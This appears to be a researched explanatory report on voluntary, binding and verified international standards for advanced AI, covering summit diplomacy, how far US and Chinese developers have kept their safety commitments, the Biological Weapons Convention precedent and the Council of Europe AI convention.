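# Voluntary and enforceable international standards for advanced AI, and whether China would comply

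## What is the difference between a voluntary, a binding and a verified standard?

International standards for advanced AI are rules, meant to apply in more than one country, on how companies and governments build, test and release the most capable AI models. Some are promises, a few are treaties, and researchers have also proposed agreements whose parties could check on one another. Advanced AI here means general-purpose models, which can be used for programming, scientific questions or office tasks, and which developers train for months on thousands of specialised processors (AI chips). Since September 2026 the US government has written "super intelligence" or "SI" where others write AI. Governments and companies disagree most about how firmly to commit themselves and who may inspect their laboratories. The hardest case is a rule that both the United States and China would have to keep,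 because they compete in this technology and distrust each other.

### One rule in four forms

Take a simple rule: no developer releases a model above a stated risk level without outside testing.

A voluntary standard is a public promise that no court or treaty body can enforce. For example, a frontier developer, meaning a company or laboratory that builds models at or near the highest level of capability, may publish a safety commitment on its website. The developer chooses the level of risk it will accept, picks who tests its models and can rewrite the commitment the next year. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the best-known promises of this kind, which leading AI organisations agreed to in May 2024.

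Governments can make the same promise, for example when ministers at a summit declare that their countries will ensure developers test before release. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), an article on how international rules differ in legal form, points out that an explicitly non-binding document can have the same content as a treaty, so strict wording alone does not make a declaration binding. The difference is that when a state breaches a non-binding document, other states can complain and apply political pressure but have no legal claim.

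A binding agreement, such as a treaty, creates obligations for states under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce them. The parties must perform it in good faith, even where it conflicts with their domestic law. A state harmed by a breach can claim reparation and, failing that, take limited measures of its own, such as withdrawing trade concessions. An AI treaty would bind states, not companies, so each government would still need a domestic law to restrain its developers. States also write exit clauses into treaties. Most arms control agreements, for example, let a party withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

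The fourth form adds inspections to the same clause. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives a very similar rule as an example. Developers would run specified tests of how far a new model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it and test again before deploying the model on a large scale. An inspecting state would have to establish which model the developer tested and which it deployed, since a clean result for a different model would be worthless.

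"Binding", "verified" and "enforced" are separate properties, and a rule can have one without the others. Verification gives one party evidence that another is keeping a rule, and it doesn't need a treaty. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Yet the June 2026 presidential order on frontier models expressly disclaims any mandatory licence or preclearance.

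Enforcement means what others do to punish a party for breaking a rule or to deter it from doing so. It can also exist separately from legal obligation. A government may suspend aid to another over a broken promise that was never law, while many binding treaties have no enforcer. Abbott and colleagues observe that almost no international institution would pass a test that required a sovereign able to compel obedience.

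Compliance is a separate concept that means doing what a rule requires, for whatever reason. A developer that had always paid for outside testing would comply with the sample rule from the first day without changing its conduct. A high rate of compliance is therefore weak evidence that a rule works.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues describe the legal character of a rule along three dimensions, each of which is a matter of degree and can vary independently. They deliberately leave compliance out of the definition so that researchers can still ask whether a more legal form leads states to comply more.

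**Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct under international law. Even treaty provisions vary in how strongly they bind. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and under the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, members need only "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies.

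**Precision** is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires. The sample rule is imprecise because it leaves open who sets the risk level, whether a tester on the developer's payroll counts as "outside", and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. A drafter could replace the risk level with a number, such as a limit on compute, the processing power used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). That would be easier to check but might miss the danger. Baker and colleagues warn that even solid proof that a developer stayed under such a limit does not show that the limit addresses the risk people care about. A precise rule is also not necessarily stricter than a vague one. A driver who normally does 50 miles an hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

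**Delegation** is the authority the parties give a third party to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. For the sample rule, this might be an agency that decides whether a particular model has crossed the line. Vague wording can work well where such a body exists. US antitrust law, for example, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and courts have decided over time what that covers. Such bodies are rarer and less used between states, so governments mostly interpret for themselves the vague rules that are supposed to govern them. Precision therefore matters more in international agreements than in domestic law.

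The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres without delegating authority to a third party. Abbott and colleagues class the US–Soviet arms control treaties, the obvious precedent for a rule between two rivals, as high in obligation and precision but low in delegation. So the lack of a world court for AI is not in itself a reason to think such a rule is impossible.

The scores in the table are rough judgements of five existing AI instruments. Abbott and colleagues did not assign them, since their article is far older than any of these texts. The American framework is national, but it applies to the country with the most computing power for AI. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025.

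| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (companies, 2024) | Low: a public promise | Low to moderate: each company sets its own risk thresholds | Low: no outside body rules on breaches |
| UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI (2024) | Low: the Assembly has no formal power to legislate | Low: general principles | Low |
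| US framework for pre-release access (June 2026) | Low: voluntary | Moderate: up to 30 days' access to designated models | Moderate: the government designates the models |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | High for states that ratify it | Low: broad principles | Low: the parties themselves review it |
| Agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | Uncertain: 29 states have signed a founding agreement | Low: few clear commitments | Uncertain: the organisation is still taking shape |

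No instrument in the table is clearly high on more than one dimension, and none lets one state see what goes on inside another's laboratories. A sixth type, the technical standard, is a published specification of how to do or test something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it usually scores low, high and low on the three dimensions.

Low scores need not mean failure. Abbott and colleagues do not claim that more law is always better, and they describe cases where a soft text came first. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer was binding but vague, and the Montreal Protocol added precise limits two years later. They also note that the whaling regime stayed at much the same legal level and that legal rules on exchange rates grew weaker. A declaration on AI may or may not lead to stronger rules.

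### Why a rule that only some states keep may fail

Many of the harms that people fear from AI need no international rule. A country worried about chatbots' effects on children can pass its own law, and its children will benefit whatever its neighbours do. Other harms cross borders. Baker and colleagues list misuse in biological and cyber attacks, accidents where people rely on unreliable systems for high-stakes work, and loss of human control over highly capable systems. Open-weight models also cross borders, because their developers publish the trained parameters online, where users in nearly every country can download, run and alter them.

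People disagree about how likely the worst of these harms are. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July 2026 that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). His statement does not predict that such harm will occur.

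For harms of this kind, a state that acts alone can fall behind its rivals without becoming much safer. Suppose that a certain type of model, if poorly secured, would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. If one state restrains its developers and a rival does not, the terrorists can use the rival's model, and the first state loses ground in a technology with military and economic value. A government that expects this will not move first, even if it would gladly keep a rule that everyone kept. Baker and colleagues saw signs of this reasoning in 2025, when lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter proposals to avoid falling behind. But they also report heavy lobbying by US technology companies, so fear of China was probably not the only cause in Washington.

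The argument does not apply to every rule. Outside testing is worthwhile even if no other country does it, because it can catch faults that would hurt the developer's own country first. The number of states that matter is also small. According to UN panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has roughly 15%. A rule that both countries followed would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power, and one that only the United States followed would still cover most of it. This weakens the claim that unilateral restraint is pointless, though a share of computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous the best model in the remaining quarter might be.

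### The international setting at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed such rules since 2023 at a series of summits: Bletchley Park in Britain (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). The next summit is in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. The summit declarations are voluntary commitments by states. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which referred to possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models. China did not sign the ministers' statement at Seoul, but it signed the Paris declaration, which the United States declined to sign.

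The same divergence appears at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American draft resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). Morning Star reported that China was among the 123 co-sponsors. That July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries gain access to AI, which 140 countries supported, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

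In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and has 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all 193 member states. Neither body makes rules. Both are temporary, as the panel has a three-year remit and the Dialogue has a mandate for two sessions, according to Tanner and colleagues. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, as did American allies in Europe and Asia. The news agency AP (2026) reported the US delegate as saying "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. The United Nations' official record, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint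 Inspection Unit Members* (2026), includes a second US objection, that the panel and the Dialogue both overstep the UN's mandate.

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. The first Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6–7 July and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United States took part at working level, through a senior adviser from the White House science office. In the written submissions beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Many states evidently attend these meetings more to gain access to AI than to set limits on it.

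At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). In late November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. The opponents included the United States, the European Union and Britain. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) shows that several opponents objected more to the procedure than to a UN role.

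These votes are weak evidence of what either power would accept in a treaty. A resolution of this sort is not binding, so China gives up little by supporting one. The United States objects to more than the UN as a forum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that Washington voted against a UN resolution on military AI, having backed a similar one in 2024, because it saw the text as a first step towards a global regime of centralised control. That objection would not obviously apply to a two-state agreement that created no central authority. Washington has also gathered partners for looser arrangements. By June 2026, 24 signatories had joined Pax Silica, its non-binding initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The Chinese-led organisation has 29 signatories and no Western members. Some experts at a July meeting that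 Tanner and colleagues summarise thought it was more about optics than clear commitments.

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its new co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The first co-chairs ended by noting that states still differed on the scope, priorities and institutional form of AI governance.

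## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

AI developers have made three main sets of joint safety promises since 2023, one to the White House, one at the Seoul summit and one through an industry alliance in China. As far as outsiders can tell, the largest American developers have done much of what they promised. Smaller firms have a weaker record, and so do the Chinese and French companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Several leading developers have also weakened their most demanding promise, which is to stop work on a model they cannot make safe.

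### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models, or deliberately attack them to find faults, and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other commitments were to label AI-generated images and sound, publish what models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The companies meant to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

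Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. For the promise to "empower" trust and safety teams, for example, they asked whether the company named such a team and gave it adequate resources or authority. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 answers. The whole group settled the rest by discussion and attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

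The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

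Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models can do, which helps to sell them. They did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) access to their models.

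A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly. A company may also have good reason to say little about how it guards its model weights, since the details could help a thief. Some of the firms that scored zero for weight security hardly develop models of their own, so the promise barely applied to them.

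Other scores are probably too high. Labelling of AI-generated content had the best average, 92%, but half of the companies made no image or audio models and so got full marks without doing anything. The eight that did averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

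The scores don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, part of OpenAI's 83% reflects things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and whether the commitment led them to change anything.

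### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a document that describes which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

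According to the text the UK government published, each framework should set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies set these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors" such as their home governments. They may change their approach if they publicly explain why, and they may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets.

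METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023, keeps a list of them. In March 2025, about a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named seven signatories that had published nothing. One of the seven, the chip company Nvidia, had published a framework by December, bringing the total to 12 of 20. METR still listed six without one: Inflection AI (United States), Mistral AI (France), the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. The other two signatories were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

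Two of the six, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), had still not published a framework by June 2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index is a graded comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. The institute's earlier *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) marked Z.ai's framework as published, but METR's list from the following month contradicts that entry, and the 2026 index reverses it. For the other four companies, METR's December 2025 count is the most recent.

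Some of the published frameworks leave out the central promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve and finds capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks contained all three elements, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. So ten months after the deadline, fewer than a third of the signatories had published a framework with all three.

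Even the fuller frameworks are hard to hold a company to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks and calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The low scores partly reflect a demanding rubric. The more serious finding is that the wording is often too vague for anyone to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it kept its word. The Seoul text says that outsiders, or at least someone, should be able to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds.

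### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, as well as the three Chinese companies on the Seoul list. China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under the guidance of the industry ministry, organised the commitments. The table compares the Seoul text with the English version of the Chinese commitments in AGORA, an online archive of AI rules (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, 2024).

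| | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for intolerable risk, set by each company | "Realistic safety risk baselines", set by each company |
| If the risk is too high | In the extreme, no development or deployment | No clause on halting |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Red-teaming before release or update, with no mention of outside testers |
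| Published evidence | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Disclosure of safety measures, with no deadline |
| Security | Model weights and insider threats | Training data, users' data and infrastructure |
| Open-source models | Not mentioned | "Appropriate safety measures" |

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found similar and sometimes identical wording in the Seoul and Chinese commitments, and concluded that the Seoul text had probably inspired the Chinese one. He suggests that the Chinese text lacks firm red lines because Beijing wanted AI to help the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate it. He also notes that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the Chinese commitments. A Chinese company may therefore feel more official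 pressure to keep its promise than an American one. But other countries can't see that pressure, so it gives them little evidence of what the company did.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, states that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. METR's list supports this for the main promise, which was to publish a framework. By December 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published one, compared with 12 of the 17 others. But three companies are a small sample, and three signatories from other countries had also published nothing.

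AI Frontiers adds that DeepSeek was absent from a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a government-backed network of research institutions, issued the text, which slightly expanded on the first commitments. One reply is that the text was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet had an opportunity to sign, and that DeepSeek and other large firms had just disclosed through CAICT how they were carrying out the first commitments.

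The document's opening is some evidence against the first part of that reply, because in it the members of CnAISDA "solemnly launch" a set of commitments, which is unusual wording for a work plan. The opening doesn't show whether anyone asked DeepSeek to sign.

The second part of the reply concerns the Chinese commitments rather than the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so its disclosures cannot show that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI kept them. They would count as evidence on the Chinese commitments, which ask companies to disclose their safety measures. Wang and colleagues relied on the same kind of self-reporting when they scored American firms, so it would be inconsistent to accept it from OpenAI and dismiss it from DeepSeek. In both cases the company chooses what to disclose. The Chinese accounts have the further problem that the body collecting them had also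 promoted the commitments.

Chinese developers may also be doing work they don't publish. An unnamed source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had tested its models for "frontier risks" (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, 2025). The newspaper noted that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, do not announce such results. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but if the account is right, a study based on public documents would give DeepSeek no credit for tests it had run.

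Some Chinese institutions have been more open. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing frontier risks. They also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory is on neither list of signatories, but what it produced is closer to what the Seoul signatories promised than anything produced by the three Chinese companies that signed.

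### Chinese, American and European developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades nine developers on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts judged evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, and five of the companies answered a survey. The scale runs from 0 to 4.3, and no company got more than a C+.

| Developer | Country | Overall score | Signed at Seoul | Safety framework published |
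|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | 0.88 | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | No | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | No | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | Yes | No |

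The five American developers average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But the American scores vary by more than the gap between those averages, and xAI scores below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral has the lowest score, although it is based in the European Union, which has gone further than most in regulating AI. Signing the Seoul commitments is evidently a poor predictor of a developer's score on its own, since Z.ai signed and Alibaba did not, and their scores are almost identical.

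The comparison probably favours companies that publish a lot about how they govern themselves, as American developers tend to do. To correct for this, the Future of Life Institute gave the graders a summary of Chinese regulation. The institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely to the rules they operate under rather than to their own initiative. Some indicators also measure agreement with a policy more than safety practice. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, and none of the American companies' leaders did.

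The graders found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers. OpenAI also disclosed that external testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A rule requiring outside tests before release would prevent this only if it counted internal use as release. Leaving out internal use would be a serious omission because some of the worst fears about AI concern models escaping their developers' control, which could happen during internal use.

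Concordia AI avoids some of the problems with relying on company documents by testing the models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which introduced the first report in 2025. The tests cover cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that first-quarter results showed safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated.

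That main finding does not rank countries. The method still matters for a rule between the United States and China because a Chinese organisation is applying the same tests to models from both countries. Such tests can show that a released model is less safe than its developer's published framework suggests, but they provide no information about unreleased models or how well the developer protects its model weights.

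The institute's graders worked under similar limits. They could not verify what companies told them and had to assume that official reports were true. They also could not assess spending on protecting model weights, which companies rarely disclose. Those facts matter most to a government deciding whether to trust a rival, and a better rubric or a larger panel would not supply them.

### What happens to promises under competition

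Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of this kind, has changed repeatedly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, more than half of them from February 2026 or later. The version in force at the end of 2025 set conditions under which Anthropic would stop developing or deploying a model. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced Anthropic's unilateral commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. These include considering a pause, and Anthropic expressly does not commit to following them on its own.

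One of the institute's graders wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still had the highest overall grade, and the graders judged its framework the most detailed. Other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements depending on what competitors do. The institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. In December 2025, these four companies were among only six whose frameworks contained thresholds and both kinds of halting condition.

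It is less clear whether any of them has broken the Seoul commitments. The text lets companies change how they meet its goals if they explain the change publicly, but it does not explicitly allow them to drop the promise to stop "in the extreme". A developer that will pause only if its competitors do seems to have changed more than its method. But the promise applies only when a model's risk exceeds a threshold and no safeguard can reduce it, and the developer makes that judgement itself. A company could therefore weaken its pledge for years before anyone could identify a model that it should have stopped.

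A serious argument for making the pledge conditional is that a developer, like a state, can lose ground by stopping alone without making anyone safer. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all of these statements depended on several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. None of the companies offered to stop first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

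The companies can be confident that nobody will soon take up such offers. But the offers do show what is missing, which is evidence that competitors are stopping too. Even a sincere voluntary commitment cannot provide that.

The newest American promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, has the same limitation. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All six had already made the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia joined only after the summit. The accord is voluntary, but an external auditor could fill a gap that the institute's graders identified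 that summer, if the auditor sees unpublished evidence and is free to report a failure.

### What the commitments achieved

The best evidence that a voluntary commitment changed conduct is the timing of the safety frameworks. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three of them. By March 2025, just after the Seoul deadline, eleven signatories had published frameworks, at least one of which was still a draft. Some of these companies might have published anyway, but the number of frameworks that appeared around the deadline suggests that it had an effect. The White House commitments had no deadline and no single document for companies to produce, which made it harder to notice when a company did nothing.

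The published frameworks let outside researchers see when one developer tests for a danger that another ignores, or when a company removes a clause, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Without a published promise, that change might have gone unnoticed.

Companies have also built some channels for sharing information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had done so, but did not say which companies had shared what. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable the channel is. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

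Voluntary frameworks have also given lawmakers a model. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes in part, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers much of what companies had promised at Seoul. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to define measurable levels of risk. Five American developers published fuller frameworks in 2025 and 2026, which the institute links to approaching deadlines under American and European law. Some of the recent improvement may therefore be due more to those laws than to the original promises.

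## What does a binding agreement add, and why do so few AI rules bind states?

The laws that led developers to publish fuller safety frameworks work because a legislature passed them and a regulator can punish a company that ignores them. No legislature or regulator has that power over states, so a treaty can do less. It changes what a government owes to other governments, and it usually obliges that government to change its own law. Very few treaty obligations cover AI. The Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI in general, opened for signature in September 2024, and two years later no state had ratified it.

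### What changes when a state ratifies

A government that signs a treaty shows that it supports the text, but it takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies, which normally requires approval at home. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must consent. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties. An American president can also make binding agreements without a Senate vote, but then Congress has less of a stake in keeping them.

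A signature alone has some legal effect. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, cites Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires a state that has signed a treaty to refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose. This duty is easy to meet when the treaty consists of general principles, and a state can end it by announcing that it no longer intends to join.

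Ratification matters most for its effect on domestic law and enforcement. To carry out a treaty on testing AI models, each government would need a statute that made outside testing a condition of release, an agency to apply it and penalties for companies that ignored it. Once these exist, a government that loses interest in the treaty has to openly repeal the law or stop enforcing it. That is harder than quietly ignoring a summit declaration, at least in a country with independent courts and a free press.

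A treaty can also settle in advance who decides a dispute. The parties may name an arbitrator or accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which can hear a case between states only if both have consented. Many security treaties provide only for consultation.

Breaking a treaty can also damage a government's reputation if the breach is discovered, because others can point to a specific promise and may doubt the government's next one. Governments can also improve their reputations by signing a treaty, before they have done anything to carry it out. Portfolio reports an argument by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, that the AI convention has so far worked as "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but signatories can claim credit for supporting it even though its institutions have not started work.

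Rules on reservations and withdrawal also determine how much a state has really accepted. Reservations let a state exclude or change provisions for itself when it joins a treaty, unless the treaty forbids them. Withdrawal rules set how much notice a state must give before it leaves. Russia left the European convention against torture on 1 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*. Its exit ended the convention committee's mandate to monitor places of detention in Russia, although Russian authorities had already been refusing to cooperate with the committee. Democracies also leave treaties, and the same report mentions Finland's decision to withdraw from the convention banning anti-personnel mines.

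### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the standard example of a treaty that binds states without any means of checking whether they comply. It forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins for hostile purposes. It took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 parties. The Soviet Union, along with the United States and Britain, was one of its three depositaries, the governments that keep a treaty's official papers.

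Soviet leaders enlarged their biological weapons programme at about the time they joined the Biological Weapons Convention. They set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories with tens of thousands of staff, which worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government voiced its suspicions in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The evidence became much clearer in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

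The convention gave other governments no good way to settle the matter sooner. A party that suspects a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty has no inspectorate. A party that complied also could not prove it. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, yet Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed for years that the Americans had a secret programme.

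Governments have tried to fix this. The parties agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol on inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. AI developers could raise the same two objections to inspections of their laboratories.

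The convention still gave other states a legal basis for demanding an explanation, and it gave Yeltsin's government an existing obligation to return to. But the ban did not stop a determined government from running one of the largest weapons programmes of its kind for nearly two decades. A treaty that only prohibited dangerous AI projects would face a similar problem, because the same chips can be used for permitted and forbidden work.

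### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, wrote its AI convention to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention, which opened for signature in Vilnius (Council of Europe, 2024), applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", but may choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures".

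The few declarations made so far differ on this choice. Norway said that it would apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union will apply them through its AI Act. Three parties could therefore ratify the same text but have different obligations to one another regarding companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek.

The convention exempts much of what worries people about advanced AI. It does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that these respect international law. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A laboratory could therefore train a highly dangerous model without coming under the convention, though the parties are still supposed to exchange information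 about risks that arise in research.

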